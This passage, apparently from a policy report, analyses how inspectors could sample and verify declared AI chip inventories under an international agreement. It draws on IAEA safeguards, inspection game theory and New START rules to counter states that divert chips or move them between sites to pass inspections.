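These numbers roughly follow the manual's general rule that each stratum's share of the checks should match its share of the material. The manual derives the rule by assuming that the diverter chooses the best strategy and the inspector responds as well as possible. It also finds that once the goal quantity and detection probability are fixed, differences between strata in the cost of a check don't change the sample sizes. If inspectors checked less in an expensive stratum to save money, that stratum would become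 the safest place to take chips from.

Strata require many more checks when each has its own percentage target. Suppose ten owners each hold 300,000 of the 3 million chips. If inspectors want to detect 3,000 missing chips anywhere in the total, a simple draw within each owner's list takes 230 checks per owner, or 2,300 in total, which is practically the same as without strata. If they instead want to detect the loss of 0.1% of any owner's chips, they need nearly 2,300 checks for every owner, or ten times as many in all. The extra checks let them draw a conclusion about each owner separately.

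Wendelberger describes a compromise at Los Alamos, where inspectors look for a 3% defect rate among the most sensitive nuclear materials and a 5% or 10% rate among others. A chip inspection regime could likewise set a stricter target for the newest models than for old ones.

Inspectors still have to travel if the list is divided into strata. If each of the 3,000 sites were its own stratum, they would have to make 3,000 visits to check at least one chip at each. With strata that contain several sites, they can visit a sample of the sites in each stratum, but the detection probability again depends on how many sites are affected.

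### Giving large sites more visits

Real sites differ greatly in size. Suppose the 3 million chips are split between 10 sites with 100,000 each and 2,000 sites with 1,000 each. If inspectors pick 34 sites at random, with every site equally likely, each large site has only a 1.7% chance of a visit, although the ten together hold a third of all the chips.

Selecting sites in proportion to size corrects this. A site's chance of a visit is the number of visits multiplied by its share of the chips. For a site of 100,000 chips, that is 34/30, which is more than one, so the inspectors visit all ten large sites. This leaves 24 visits for the 2,000 small sites. If the small sites varied in size, the inspectors could keep selecting them in proportion to size and check the same number of chips at each site visited. Every chip at these sites would then have the same chance of being checked, because a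 larger site's higher chance of a visit would exactly offset the smaller share of its chips checked.

Visiting all ten large sites with certainty works well against diversion from them. If 3,000 chips are missing from one site, 100 checks there have a 95% chance of finding a defect. If 300 are missing from each of the ten, the 100 checks at any one site have only a 26% chance, but all 1,000 checks together have a 95% chance.

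As a result, each small site has a 1.2% chance of a visit instead of 1.7%, and the chance of catching an owner who has emptied three of them falls from 5% to 3.6%. Selection by size also relies on the sizes that owners declare, so an owner who leaves half a site's chips off the list makes a visit to that site less likely.

Small diversions from a large site are also hard to detect. With 10 chips missing, 100 checks have a 65% chance of finding a defect at a site of 1,000 chips, but only about a 1% chance at a site of 100,000. Keeping the 65% chance at the larger site would take about 10,000 checks. Ausvet's calculator offers users the same choice for herds, between a fixed number of tests per herd and a fixed chance of detecting infection in each one. Inspectors can avoid most of the extra checks at large sites if they only need to detect thousands of missing chips in total, since several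 thousand chips are a noticeable share of even a very large site.

### Giving risky sites more visits

Inspectors can also visit a site more often because of who owns it, where it is, or what they found last time. Avellar and Grunewald would choose sites partly by risk and compliance history, and CNAS suggests more inspections for buyers with a higher risk of smuggling and fewer for trusted firms. British plant health inspectors already vary how often they visit. *Commodity risk assessment of Fagus sylvatica plants from the UK* gives the examples of a large nursery that propagates plants from abroad, which receives 10 visits a year, and a small shop selling local plants, which receives one every two years.

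Targeting can reduce the number of visits if the risk factors are right. *Using scenario tree modelling for targeted herd sampling* (Blickenstorfer, Schwermer and colleagues, 2011) used published research and expert opinion to estimate which Swiss farms were most likely to have two cattle diseases. For a 99% chance of detecting a disease present in 0.2% of herds, the targeted sample needed 1,241 farms for one disease and 1,750 for the other. A simple random sample would need about 2,300 farms by the logarithmic formula, even with a perfect test.

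Focusing on risky sites could greatly raise the chance of detecting missing chips, but it could also greatly lower it. Suppose inspectors with 86 visits regard 300 of the 3,000 equal-sized sites as risky, and split their visits equally between those and the other 2,700. If someone has emptied three sites and all three are on the risky list, the detection probability is 37%, compared with 8.4% if the inspectors had chosen all the sites at random. If none of the three is on the list, it is 4.7%. Unlike a cattle disease, an owner who knows how inspectors rate his sites can take chips from the ones they consider low-risk. Inspectors therefore need to visit some low-risk sites at random.

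Inspectors might not rate the sites accurately. In a review of controls on exports to Russia and Belarus, the US Commerce Department's inspector general found weaknesses in how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) identifies and selects high-risk shipments for end-use checks (OIG, 2026). BIS has much more experience with shipments than it would have with data centers in the first years of a chip inspection regime.

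Inspected states may also object to unequal treatment. *Risk-Targeted Selection of Agricultural Holdings for Post-Epidemic Surveillance* notes that a survey could cost less if the number of animals tested varied freely from farm to farm, but that such a design would be hard to compute and might be harder to justify to farmers and decision makers. A state whose data centers received ten times as many visits as its neighbor's would presumably ask why, and a published rule based on size or past discrepancies would be easier to defend than an inspector's judgment.

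An owner with a good record can receive either fewer visits or fewer checks per visit. *Risk Based Sampling*, a manual from the North American Plant Protection Organization, calls the first option reduced frequency and the second reduced intensity. If each visit has a fixed cost equal to that of 100 checks, cutting the checks per visit from 100 to 30 would save 35% of the total cost, but the chance of finding 10 missing chips at a site would fall by 60%. Visiting half as often would save 50% and halve the chance of a visit in any given year. Reducing visits is therefore better when the main concern is small diversions, while reducing checks is better when the main concern is that an owner might empty whole sites.

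## Where a cheating state would take chips from

A state that signs an inspection agreement will usually know how the inspectors choose sites, because it helped negotiate the rules, but it will not know which sites they will draw next. If it decides to divert chips, it will presumably take them from wherever the rules make discovery least likely. Inspectors therefore have to judge a sampling plan by its detection probability where diversion is least likely to be detected.

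*Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) distinguishes inspections with an adversary from factory quality control, where inspectors also check samples but no one is trying to hide the faulty products. Game theorists have studied inspections with an adversary since the early 1960s, at first for arms control. *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (Dresher, 1962) allowed for a state that tampers with the stock from which inspectors draw their sample.

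### The inspection game

The basic model in Avenhaus (2004), *Applications of Inspection Games*, has two players, the state and the inspectors. The state gets zero if it complies, gains d if it cheats undetected, and loses b if it is caught. The inspectors also get zero if the state complies. They lose something if they catch a violation and more if they miss one, so they would rather prevent cheating than catch it.

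Ticket checks on public transport show why the inspectors in such a game act at random. If nobody checked tickets, passengers who cared only about money would never buy one. If inspectors checked everyone, all the passengers would pay, but the transport company would spend a lot on checks that brought in no fines. The solution is a mixed strategy, in which a player chooses between actions with fixed probabilities. If the fare is €3 and the fine is €60, inspectors should check 5% of passengers, so that a passenger without a ticket pays an average of €3 in fines, the same as the fare.

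According to Avenhaus, Munich checked tickets at close to the rate this model recommends, but the fines covered only about half the cost of the inspectors, partly because regular fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before any tickets were checked. Inspecting at the right rate is therefore not enough if the people being inspected can anticipate the inspections.

The inspectors' best plan for chips is to make the detection probability the same at every site the state might take them from. If one site had a lower probability than the others, the state would take chips from there, and the inspectors could do better by moving some of their effort to that site, unless they were already visiting it every time.

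In the IAEA manual, the same reasoning gives samples of 479 and 477 items for the two largest strata of the uranium fuel plant described earlier. The ordinary formula, which involves no game theory, gives 470 and 475. The difference hardly matters as long as inspectors sample every stratum, but matters much more when they can visit only some of the sites.

### Eleven sites and three visits

Suppose a state declares one large site with 10,000 chips and ten small sites with 1,000 each. Inspectors can visit three sites and check 50 chips at each. The state wants to divert 1,000 chips. It cannot return them after inspectors announce a visit, and it leaves no convincing substitutes.

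The large site holds half of all the chips, so inspectors who select sites in proportion to size will visit it every time. If the state takes the 1,000 chips from this site, 10% of its chips are missing, and 50 checks have a 99.5% chance of finding a defect. But the inspectors have only two visits left for the ten small sites, so each has a 20% chance of a visit. If the state empties one of them instead, it escapes detection 80% of the time.

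To remove this weakness, the inspectors should visit the large site and two random small sites 27.4% of the time, and three random small sites the other 72.6% of the time. Each small site then has a 27.3% chance of a visit (20% of 27.4% plus 30% of 72.6%). The detection probability at the large site is also 27.3% (99.5% of 27.4%).

If the state picks one of the 11 sites at random and takes all 1,000 chips from it, three visits have at most a 3 in 11 chance of including that site, whichever sites the inspectors choose. No plan with three visits can have a higher chance of detecting the diversion. Checking more chips per visit would barely help, because inspectors at the right site would almost always detect a diversion of this size with 50 checks. An extra visit would raise the detection probability by about nine percentage points.

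The state could also try splitting the diversion over several sites. The table gives the detection probability for six ways of taking 1,000 chips.

| Where the state takes the chips | Large site visited every time | Equalized plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 from the large site | 99.5% | 27% |
| 1,000 from one small site | 20% | 27% |
| 500 from the large site, 500 from one small site | 94% | 48% |
| 500 from each of two small sites | 38% | 49% |
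| 200 from each of five small sites | 78% | 88% |
| 100 from each of ten small sites | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Under the equalized plan, taking chips from more than one site always makes detection more likely. A cheating state therefore does best by taking them all from a single site, and it doesn't matter which one.

The inspectors can visit the large site this rarely, even though it holds half the chips, because the state needs only 1,000 chips and every site has that many. Size matters more when the goal quantity is smaller. If the state diverts only 100 chips, 50 checks have a 40% chance of finding a defect at the large site, compared with 99.6% at a small site. The inspectors should then visit the large site about 60% of the time and each small site about 24% of the time, which gives a detection probability of about 24% at every site.

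Chips can also be easier to take undetected where the checks themselves are weak. Reardon, Mullen and Harms (1981), in *Calculation of Parameters for Inspection Planning and Evaluation*, examined inspections of plants that make uranium fuel. They found that inspectors could detect the removal of part of an item's uranium if it happened before workers loaded the fuel pellets into rods. After that, inspectors probably could not detect it without additional measures such as surveillance.

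Spare chips in a storeroom could be a similar weak point because attestation can't cover them. If a visit to one of the ten small sites had a 50% chance of exposing a diversion, inspectors would have to visit it twice as often as the others, and the detection probability at every site would fall to 25%. If the checks at a site could never expose a diversion, more visits would not help.

### Taking many chips from one site or a few from each

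Concentrating the diversion works in this example because taking 100 chips from a small site already makes a visit there almost certain to expose the state. Taking the other 900 from the same site adds almost no risk, but taking them from other sites means that visits to those sites could expose it too. The three emptied sites in the earlier 3,000-site example were hard to find for the same reason.

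If inspectors visit every site, the state can do slightly better by taking chips from many sites than from one. Suppose inspectors check five chips at each of ten sites that hold 1,000 chips each, and the state wants 200. If it takes all 200 from one site, it has a 33% chance of escaping detection. If it takes 20 from each site, the chance is 36%. The difference almost disappears when a smaller share of the chips is missing, which is why the IAEA's calculation treats all splits as equally risky.

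Spreading the diversion across sites is much better for the state when small shortfalls go unnoticed. If the inspectors rely on a rough measurement of each site that can't reveal a shortfall of 5% or less, the state could take 500 chips from the large site and 50 from each small one. It would then have its 1,000 chips with no risk of detection, even if the inspectors visited all 11 sites. A rule that excuses the first few defects at each site would also encourage spreading.

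Inspectors have a similar choice about how to divide their effort. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* (Avenhaus and Kilgour, 2004) considers an inspector with two independent parties to watch. The inspector should spend all the effort on one party, picked at random, if each extra unit of effort adds more to the detection probability than the last, and divide it between both if each extra unit adds less.

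Both situations can arise with chips, because each visit has a fixed cost. Suppose two owners each have a site with 1,000 chips, inspectors want to detect 10 missing chips at a site, and a visit has a fixed cost of 100 units, where one unit is the cost of checking one chip. With a budget of 250 units, inspectors can check 25 chips at both sites, which gives a 22% chance of detection at each. Picking one site at random and checking 150 chips there is better, because it raises the chance of detection for each owner to 40%. With 400 units, visiting both sites is better, because checking 100 chips at each gives a 65% chance, while checking 300 at one randomly chosen site gives 49%.

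### A state that directs many owners

The calculation changes if the owners are not independent. Shavit considers a government that forces several firms to contribute a small fraction of their chips to a forbidden training run. An inspector who audited only one of the firms would find little evidence of the run.

For example, a state might have 100 owners, each with one site and 10,000 chips. To get 10,000 chips, it could order each owner to give up 100. Inspectors auditing one owner would need 29 checks to detect a 10% loss with 95% confidence. But only 1% of this owner's chips are missing, so those 29 checks have a 25% chance of finding a defect.

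If the inspectors count a defect at any owner as evidence about the state, they can detect this scheme with little travel. Visiting three owners and checking 100 chips at each gives them a 95% chance of detecting it. However, a state that knew about this plan would empty one owner's site instead, and three visits would have only a 3% chance of finding that site.

Shavit's solution is to sample all the owners as though they were one large owner. In this example, 299 checks drawn from the full list of a million chips would have a 95% chance of finding a defect however the state had divided the diversion. But these checks would be scattered over about 95 of the 100 sites. A single missing chip would also not prove that the state had ordered a diversion, so inspectors would have to investigate further.

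At a global scale, this approach would also need many inspectors. Shavit estimated the inspections needed to monitor 10 million chips, each three times as powerful as an H100, for a forbidden training run of about 10^25 calculations. Inspectors would have to check about 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of detecting the run within 30 days of its end. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. With 20 million chips of the same power, closer to the current world total, the number of chips checked and the number of inspectors would both double. Shavit expects the method to be feasible only for the largest training runs, which use more chips and so require smaller samples.

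### How much detection is enough

The earlier examples aimed to detect a diversion with 90% or 95% probability. Deterring the state from attempting one can require a higher or lower detection probability.

In Avenhaus's model, a state that cheats gains d if it escapes detection and loses b if it doesn't. With a detection probability of P, cheating is worth (1 − P)d − Pb on average. This is less than zero, the payoff for complying, when

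P > d / (d + b)

If the penalty equals the gain, a detection probability above 50% is enough. The next table applies the formula to the example with 11 sites and 1,000 diverted chips.

| Penalty compared with gain | Detection probability must exceed | Visits needed |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the gain | 80% | 9 |
| Equal to the gain | 50% | 6 |
| 3 times the gain | 25% | 3 |
| 9 times the gain | 10% | 2 |

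The equalized plan with three visits therefore deters a state only if the penalty is at least 2.7 times the gain. If the inspectors visited the large site every time, the penalty would have to be more than four times the gain. With a 95% detection probability, a penalty slightly more than a nineteenth of the gain would be enough to deter a state.

The penalty has to fall on whoever decides to divert the chips. A fine might deter a company from selling its chips, but a government that had ordered the diversion could reimburse the company. For a government, the penalty might be the loss of access to foreign chips or the collapse of the agreement. Even these might seem small to a government that believed the diverted chips would give it a decisive military advantage.

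The detection probability also depends on how much time the inspectors have. If they repeat the equalized plan with a new draw each time and the chips remain missing, the probability rises from 27% after one round to 72% after four. But the later rounds deter the state only if it still needs to keep the diversion secret when they take place. Avenhaus and Krieger report that the IAEA sets deadlines based on how long it takes to turn nuclear material into weapon components, from seven days for plutonium metal to a year for low-enriched uranium. For chips, the deadline might be the time needed to complete a forbidden training run.

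Inspectors can strengthen deterrence by publishing their plan. *Putting the Other Side “On Notice” Can Induce Compliance in Arms Control* (Kilgour and Brams, 1992) compares a game in which both sides choose at the same time with one in which the inspector first announces a strategy and commits to it. Certain compliance is never an equilibrium of the first game, but in the second the inspector can always deter a violation if the detection probability is above a threshold. A chip inspectorate could publish the probability of a visit to each site and the number of checks per visit, while keeping the draw secret.

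The commitment has to be credible, because an inspector who has deterred cheating may be tempted to save money by inspecting less. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, notes this temptation and recommends a margin for error. In the model, a state switches from complying to cheating as soon as deterrence falls below the threshold, so a small mistake in setting up the inspections can have serious consequences. Inspectors who think they need 50% should therefore aim higher.

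### Whether states behave like players in a game

These models treat a state as a potential cheater even after it has ratified an agreement, and officials and political scientists have often complained about this. Avenhaus replies that nobody can show that compliance is a state's best choice without working out what would happen if it cheated. The assumption is needed for that analysis and is not an accusation against any particular state.

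A more serious objection is that states may not calculate like the players in the model. Ministries may disagree about what the chips are worth, and a leader may underestimate the chance of getting caught or not care about the penalty. In *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter of their book *Compliance Quantified* (1996), the game theorists Avenhaus and Canty ask whether "optimal" inspection strategies have much relevance to real conflicts, and point out that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases.

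This objection barely affects the detection calculation. The 27% in the example is the lowest detection probability the state can achieve, so a state that chose its sites carelessly or split the diversion for political reasons would face at least that probability. To calculate this minimum, the inspectors need only technical facts, such as the number of chips at each site and how well their checks work.

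Deterrence is more vulnerable, because it depends on how the state values the gain and the penalty, and inspectors can't measure either. Weissenberger therefore assumes that the state could be one of three types: one that always complies, one that always violates, and one that inspections can deter. If the third type is likely enough, inspectors should design their system for deterrence. Otherwise, they should base it on how likely they think a violation is and on the harm from missing one or raising a false alarm. If the state might be one that always violates, a 27% detection probability is too low, even if the penalty is high. The probability must be high enough to give other states a good chance of learning about the diversion in time to respond.

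## Moving chips between sites to pass an inspection

The example with 11 sites assumed that a state cannot return diverted chips once inspectors have announced a visit. All the sampling formulas depend on a similar assumption: each chip is either present or missing, and this does not change between when inspectors choose what to check and when they check it. An owner who can move chips in that time can fill the gaps before anyone looks. Companies have fooled auditors in the same way by moving stock between warehouses.

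### Nine full sites out of ten

Suppose a state declares ten sites with 1,000 chips each but has secretly sold 500 chips from one of them. Inspectors announce that they will visit nine sites on the same day and count every chip. They have a 90% chance of visiting the site with the shortage if no chips move, but no chance of finding the shortage if the state can move chips during the notice period. The state still has 9,500 chips and needs only 9,000 to fill the nine sites, so it can bring in 500 from the tenth.

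More careful counting would not help, because each of the nine sites really does contain 1,000 chips on the day. Only a simultaneous visit to the tenth site would reveal the shortage. In general, a state can hide any shortage no larger than the number of chips declared at the sites the inspectors skip. With five simultaneous visits instead of nine, it could hide the loss of 5,000 chips. If the visits were one after another, with enough time in between, the state could fill all ten sites in turn by moving the same 1,000 chips ahead of the inspectors.

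Borrowing means covering a shortage at one site with chips from another. It is a serious problem for the two-stage plans described earlier, which save money by skipping most sites. When inspectors visit 34 of 3,000 sites, the state could borrow from almost 3 million chips at the other sites. Simultaneous visits can therefore prevent borrowing only within a small group of sites, such as all the data centers in one region, and only if chips from outside the region can't arrive in time.

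### What serial numbers change

The declared inventory lists a chip borrowed from the tenth site under that site, so the chip can't stand in for a missing one at the first site if inspectors look for specific serial numbers. Half of the chips on the first site's list are missing, so if inspectors draw just five serial numbers at random from that list, they have a 97% chance of asking for at least one missing chip, however many borrowed chips are in the hall.

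The state then has to bring back the specific chips that inspectors ask for, or give other chips a false identity. If it relabeled borrowed chips, inspectors would learn no more than they would from a count, because the chips would be missing from the tenth site, where no inspector would be present to notice. Attestation would expose the false labels.

A state can realistically bring the original chips back only if it still controls them. This may be impossible if a smuggler has sold them abroad, but a government that has moved them to a secret data center in the same country can truck them back. The number it has to return depends on what the inspectors reveal in advance. If they name only the site, the state has to return all 500 missing chips to be safe. If they also send a list of 100 serial numbers to check, it has to return only the missing chips on that list, about 50. This is another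 reason to draw the serial numbers only in the hall.

A state could also change the list by reporting that 500 chips have moved from the tenth site to the first, so that the borrowed chips' serial numbers match it. Inspectors can prevent this by using a list that the state finalized before they named the site, and by requiring notice of transfers. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* describes a similar rule in New START, the last treaty that limited US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. Russia had to notify the United States 48 hours before any missile left the factory, which gave the United States time to watch with satellites and other intelligence sources. If owners had to report chip transfers 48 hours ahead, any unreported arrival of chips after inspectors named a site would itself be a violation.

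### How long a move takes

Five hundred H100s fill 63 servers. As a rough estimate, suppose two technicians need half an hour to disconnect a server and take it out of its rack, and an hour to install and connect it at the other end. With ten pairs of technicians at each site, removing the servers takes about three and a half hours and installing them takes seven. Loading and unloading the trucks might take an hour each, and a 500 km drive about seven hours. The whole move would take about 20 hours. With one pair at each site, it would take more than four days.

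These times are assumptions and could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A state that expected inspections could shorten them by keeping trucks ready and leaving the cables in place, but servers with 72 chips in one rack would probably be harder to move. Designers of an inspection regime could time a real move before deciding how much notice to give.

The amount of work for the technicians also depends on the type of check. They can skip most of the cabling if inspectors only read labels, but they have to get the servers running for attestation.

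A single server could make the same trip in about nine hours. This is a weakness in Avellar and Grunewald's embassy proposal, because it allows 24 to 48 hours, and an owner could easily retrieve a chip from a secret site a day's drive away in that time.

### Seven remedies

The table compares seven ways to stop a state from moving chips to pass an inspection.

| Remedy | What it assumes | Main cost |
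|---|---|---|
| Notice shorter than transport time | Inspectors can reach the site before the chips can | Inspectors stationed nearby, and owners who admit them almost immediately |
| Freeze on movements | Someone would notice if the owner broke it | Delayed deliveries and repairs |
| Simultaneous visits | No site within reach is left out | Many teams working on the same day |
| Seals and tags | Nobody can copy or reattach them undetected | A first visit to attach them, and a new seal after each repair |
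| Cameras | The owner can't block them or fake the footage | Equipment, staff to review the footage, and some loss of secrecy |
| Monitored gates | Inspectors know about every exit | Permanent staff or equipment at each site |
| Repeat visits | The second visit comes as a surprise | More travel |

Short notice is the simplest remedy if inspectors are already close by. By the estimate above, an owner given 12 hours' notice would not have time to move 500 chips between sites 500 km apart, but would if the sites were in the same city and it had plenty of staff. To shorten the notice without completely surprising their hosts, inspectors can announce in advance that they are coming to the country but name the site only after they land.

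### New START's rules on movement

New START used this approach. It allowed 18 on-site inspections a year, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Up to ten could be "Type One" inspections at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, where inspectors could choose one missile and count its warheads. The rest were "Type Two", which covered items such as missiles in storage.

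The treaty's *Annex on Inspection Activities* gave the team leader up to four hours after the team landed to name the site. The host had to freeze movements there within an hour of the site being named. When one inspection followed directly after another, the host had up to 24 hours to take the team to the new site. The freeze largely removed the need for very short notice, because the host had only an hour to move anything even if the inspectors arrived a day later.

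During the freeze for a Type One inspection, the host could not remove missiles, their first stages or mobile launchers from the base, nor any container, closed vehicle or covered object large enough to hold one. The freeze lasted until the inspectors had chosen what to inspect, and it stayed on the chosen items until the inspectors reached them. Emergency work on a missile, launcher, submarine or bomber was exempt.

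These rules stopped items from leaving, but the list of restrictions did not mention arrivals. This makes sense for a treaty that capped the number of weapons, because a state that cheated would have had too many missiles and would have wanted to hide some before inspectors came. A state that has diverted chips has too few at its declared sites and would want to bring some in. A freeze for chip inspections therefore has to cover arrivals, and also departures if the number of chips at a site is capped.

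A freeze is also harder to verify for chips than for missiles. Satellites can see missiles and their launchers, but a server fits in a van, and vans visit data centers all the time. Until the inspectors arrived, they would need cameras at the loading docks or someone at the gate to avoid relying on the owner's word that no chips had moved.

A freeze should cause little disruption at a finished data center, because the chips can keep running. At the replacement rate reported earlier, a hall with 10,000 chips needs to replace one about every eight days, so a one-day freeze would seldom delay a replacement. A site under construction might receive servers every day, so a freeze would disrupt it much more. In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) lists limiting disruption among the pressures on negotiators of nuclear inspections, so owners of sites under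 construction would probably ask for exemptions.

On bases made up of separate areas, New START's annex also did not count the connecting roads as part of the inspection site. Vehicles on those roads were exempt from the freeze and from inspection until they reached one of the areas. If the same rule applied to a data center with several buildings, a van carrying servers between two halls when the freeze began would be exempt until it arrived, so the freeze should cover the entire property.

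Inspectors also had to be sure that the host had taken them to the right missile silo, since silos look much alike. The annex let them confirm a silo's coordinates with a satellite navigation receiver. The host supplied the receiver, and the inspectors checked the seal on its container for tampering. Chip inspectors should confirm their location in a similar way, because a state could leave its chips in place and drive the inspectors to the same hall twice.

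### Identifiers on missiles and chips

Under the annex, each side marked every missile and heavy bomber with a unique, permanent identifier and gave the other side the data. If a missile was stored in a canister, the canister also had to carry the missile's identifier. Inspectors could then read the identifiers on all the undeployed missiles that were at the site when the freeze began. The Union of Concerned Scientists says these identifiers were used together with data exchanges and inspections to track Russia's mobile missiles.

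The inspected side applied the identifiers using its own technology, so it could have put the same one on two missiles. The other side could have detected this only by seeing both missiles or finding a contradiction in the records of their locations. Chip inspectors would have this problem mainly with states that make their own chips. They should also avoid relying on labels on a server's housing because, as with a numbered missile canister, the housing may be in place when its contents are not.

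New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement (Tuổi Trẻ, *Nga cảnh báo thế giới bước vào thời kỳ nguy hiểm về*), so it now serves only as a precedent. Two days later, in the podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over*, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. By August there was no dialogue on the subject, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). The Kremlin was still calling for talks to resume in October.

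### How nuclear inspectors guard against borrowing

The IAEA also has to guard against borrowing, and uses the same term. Its basic method is to count and measure nuclear material and compare the results with the declared figures and the operator's records, according to Nuclear Engineering International. A plant with a shortage could pass this check by borrowing material from another plant. One defense is to inspect both plants at the same time, so that the same material can't be counted at both.

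At some plants that make uranium fuel, the IAEA uses short-notice random inspections, whose dates the operator doesn't know in advance. The operator regularly reports what the plant has received and produced, and can't alter these reports after learning of a visit. Inspectors can then check whether the material matches the reports. A chip owner could file reports in the same way, and would have to commit to a location for each chip before knowing whether inspectors would come.

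### Watching chips between visits

Seals, cameras and monitored gates can show whether chips have moved between inspections. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that inspectors visit data centers, count the chips and set up security cameras, mainly to make sure declared chips don't leave. They say physical inspections could start immediately, whereas methods that use the chips themselves to verify their location remotely probably need better security against tampering.

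Camera monitoring depends on an accurate first count. If 500 chips are already missing or fake when the cameras go up, the footage will show an undisturbed hall. If a camera fails, the record will have a gap and inspectors would have to check a new sample. Cameras covering only doors and loading docks would reveal less about the owner's business than cameras pointed at the racks, but they would miss a swap inside the hall. Baker expects owners to worry about any inspectors or equipment close to sensitive information, but notes that states accepted such access in nuclear arms control.

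A seal shows whether someone has opened or removed a particular server. At eight chips per server, a site with 1,000 chips would need 125 seals, slightly more than the 100 unique tamper-proof seals that New START's annex allowed each inspection team. At the next visit, the inspectors could check the seals and spend most of their time on servers without an intact seal, much as Los Alamos does with its nuclear material. But technicians open servers to fix fans, memory and network cards as well as chips, so at a busy site they would often break seals for innocent reasons.

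Seals can also prevent swaps during a visit. Under New START, hosts could work out of the inspectors' sight when they took an object off a missile for a radiation test. The inspectors could first check that the room contained no similar objects, then either watch all the exits or seal them. Chip inspectors who need a whole day to cover several halls could seal each hall when they finish it, so that nobody could move its servers to a hall they haven't inspected yet.

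The main precedent for monitored gates is START, the treaty that preceded New START. Under the US State Department's *Annex 5 to the Inspection Protocol*, monitors could examine vehicles leaving certain missile factories. If a covered object was declared to be a monitored missile or part, the escort had to show that it was the declared type. New START replaced this permanent monitoring in Russia with the 48-hour notices.

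Gates are less effective at stopping chips than missiles, which are too large to take out in a car. A technician could drive out with a few chips, and searching every employee would be expensive and unpopular. Monitors could concentrate on freight, because removing 500 chips a few at a time would take many trips. Gates would probably be most useful at factories and the largest data centers, where one team could watch many chips.

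### Going back soon after the first visit

Repeat visits can reveal borrowing because it moves the shortage to another site. In the example with ten sites, suppose inspectors announce visits to three sites and count all the chips there. The state fills those three sites, so the shortage must be at one of the other seven. If the inspectors then go straight to three of the seven, chosen at random, and arrive before anyone can move more chips, they have a 43% chance of finding it. If they had announced all six visits at the start, they would have had no chance.

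New START's annex allowed a team to inspect sites in succession. The team could name its next site before finishing at the current one and go there without returning to its point of entry. The freeze at the new site again had to begin within an hour.

A second visit to the same site is useful when inspectors suspect that a state brought the site's own diverted chips back just for the first inspection. The serial numbers would all have been correct on the first visit, so only a second one can show whether the chips have stayed. Inspectors should sometimes return within days, because a state that could count on a year without visits could send the chips away again as soon as the inspectors left.

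### How long a diversion can last

The IAEA plans how often inspectors visit around its "detection time", the deadline for noticing a diversion. Under the IAEA's definition, quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, inspectors who can't rule out undeclared nuclear activities in a state should assume that it already has all the secret facilities it needs to turn the diverted material into weapon components. The equivalent for chips would be to assume that a building with power and cooling is ready, so that a forbidden training run could begin as soon as the chips arrived.

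The next table uses the equalized plan for 11 sites, in which each round of three visits has a 27% chance of detecting the diversion. It assumes that the run takes 90 days, that inspectors carry out the rounds at regular intervals, and that the state diverts the chips the day after one of them.

| Time between rounds | Visits a year | Rounds during the run | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
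| 13 weeks | 12 | 0 | 0% |
| 2 months | 18 | 1 | 27% |
| 1 month | 36 | 2 | 47% |
| 1 week | 156 | 12 | 98% |

With inspection rounds 13 weeks apart, the state can finish the run and return the chips before the inspectors come back. Even New START's allowance of 18 inspections a year would give the inspectors only one round to find the diversion.

Random dates help when visits are infrequent. If inspectors hold an average of four rounds a year at completely random times, the detection probability rises from 0% to about 24% without increasing the average number of visits. However, there is a 37% chance that no round takes place during the 90 days, and random dates set no upper limit on how long a diversion could last before the next visit. Inspectors can avoid very long gaps by setting a maximum interval between visits and adding surprise visits within it.

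Frequent visits can't make up for long notice, because a state with enough warning could return its chips in time to pass every inspection and lose little computing time. Even with weekly rounds, inspectors would visit the affected site only about once every 26 days on average. If each visit kept the chips away from the secret data center for two days, the state would lose about 8% of their computing time.

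## False alarms and when a discrepancy should count

The sample sizes so far are based on the assumption that an honest list has no errors, so inspectors can treat a single missing chip as a sign of diversion. But real lists do have errors. If inspectors raise an alarm at every error, they will accuse honest owners on most visits, and alarms will soon be very weak evidence of diversion.

### Innocent reasons for a missing chip

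A technician may have replaced a failed chip with a new one that has a different serial number. The old chip could be in a storeroom, scrapped, or on its way back to the manufacturer for repair. Staff may also have moved a working chip to another rack, mistyped a serial number, or recorded a change correctly but not reported it yet.

Moves can cause more inventory errors than chip failures do, because technicians usually move whole servers. In a hall with 10,000 chips in 1,250 servers, moving seven servers without updating the rack map makes 56 entries wrong. If 0.45% of chips were replaced each year, failures would take about 15 months to cause as many errors. But errors from moves are easy to resolve because the chips are still in the building. There seem to be no published figures on how often data-center staff mistype serial numbers or report changes late.

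A chip can also be in the right place but unable to prove its identity. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, studied the 1,056 chips at the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications and found that an average server was out of service 0.6% to 0.7% of the time. At that rate, an inspector who tried to attest 299 chips would have about an 85% chance of drawing at least one that couldn't respond. In one case, a server was unavailable for 19 hours after a memory error. If a chip can't respond, inspectors should read its label and test it again later before counting it as a defect.

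### Failures and replacements

The replacement rate of about 0.45% a year at that center is based on only six replacements. Staff replaced four of 448 A100s in 895 days and two of 608 H100s in 146 days, which is about 0.4% and 0.8% a year. With so few cases, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 1%. The count also excludes the testing period before the system opened, when errors were about ten times as frequent and staff also replaced hardware. A newly built site would probably have more replacements.

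CNAS guessed in 2023 that about 5% of AI chips would fail each year. It based this on Titan, an older supercomputer whose chips failed after about three years on average, although the manufacturer's specification implied 16. CNAS assumed that A100s would also fail five times as often as specified, which raised the estimated annual failure rate from 0.92% to about 5%. Its most optimistic estimate was 0.67%. Titan may be a poor guide, because some of its original chips failed unusually early and the replacements installed in 2017 lasted much longer, according to *GATE* (2025), a paper on the economics of AI automation.

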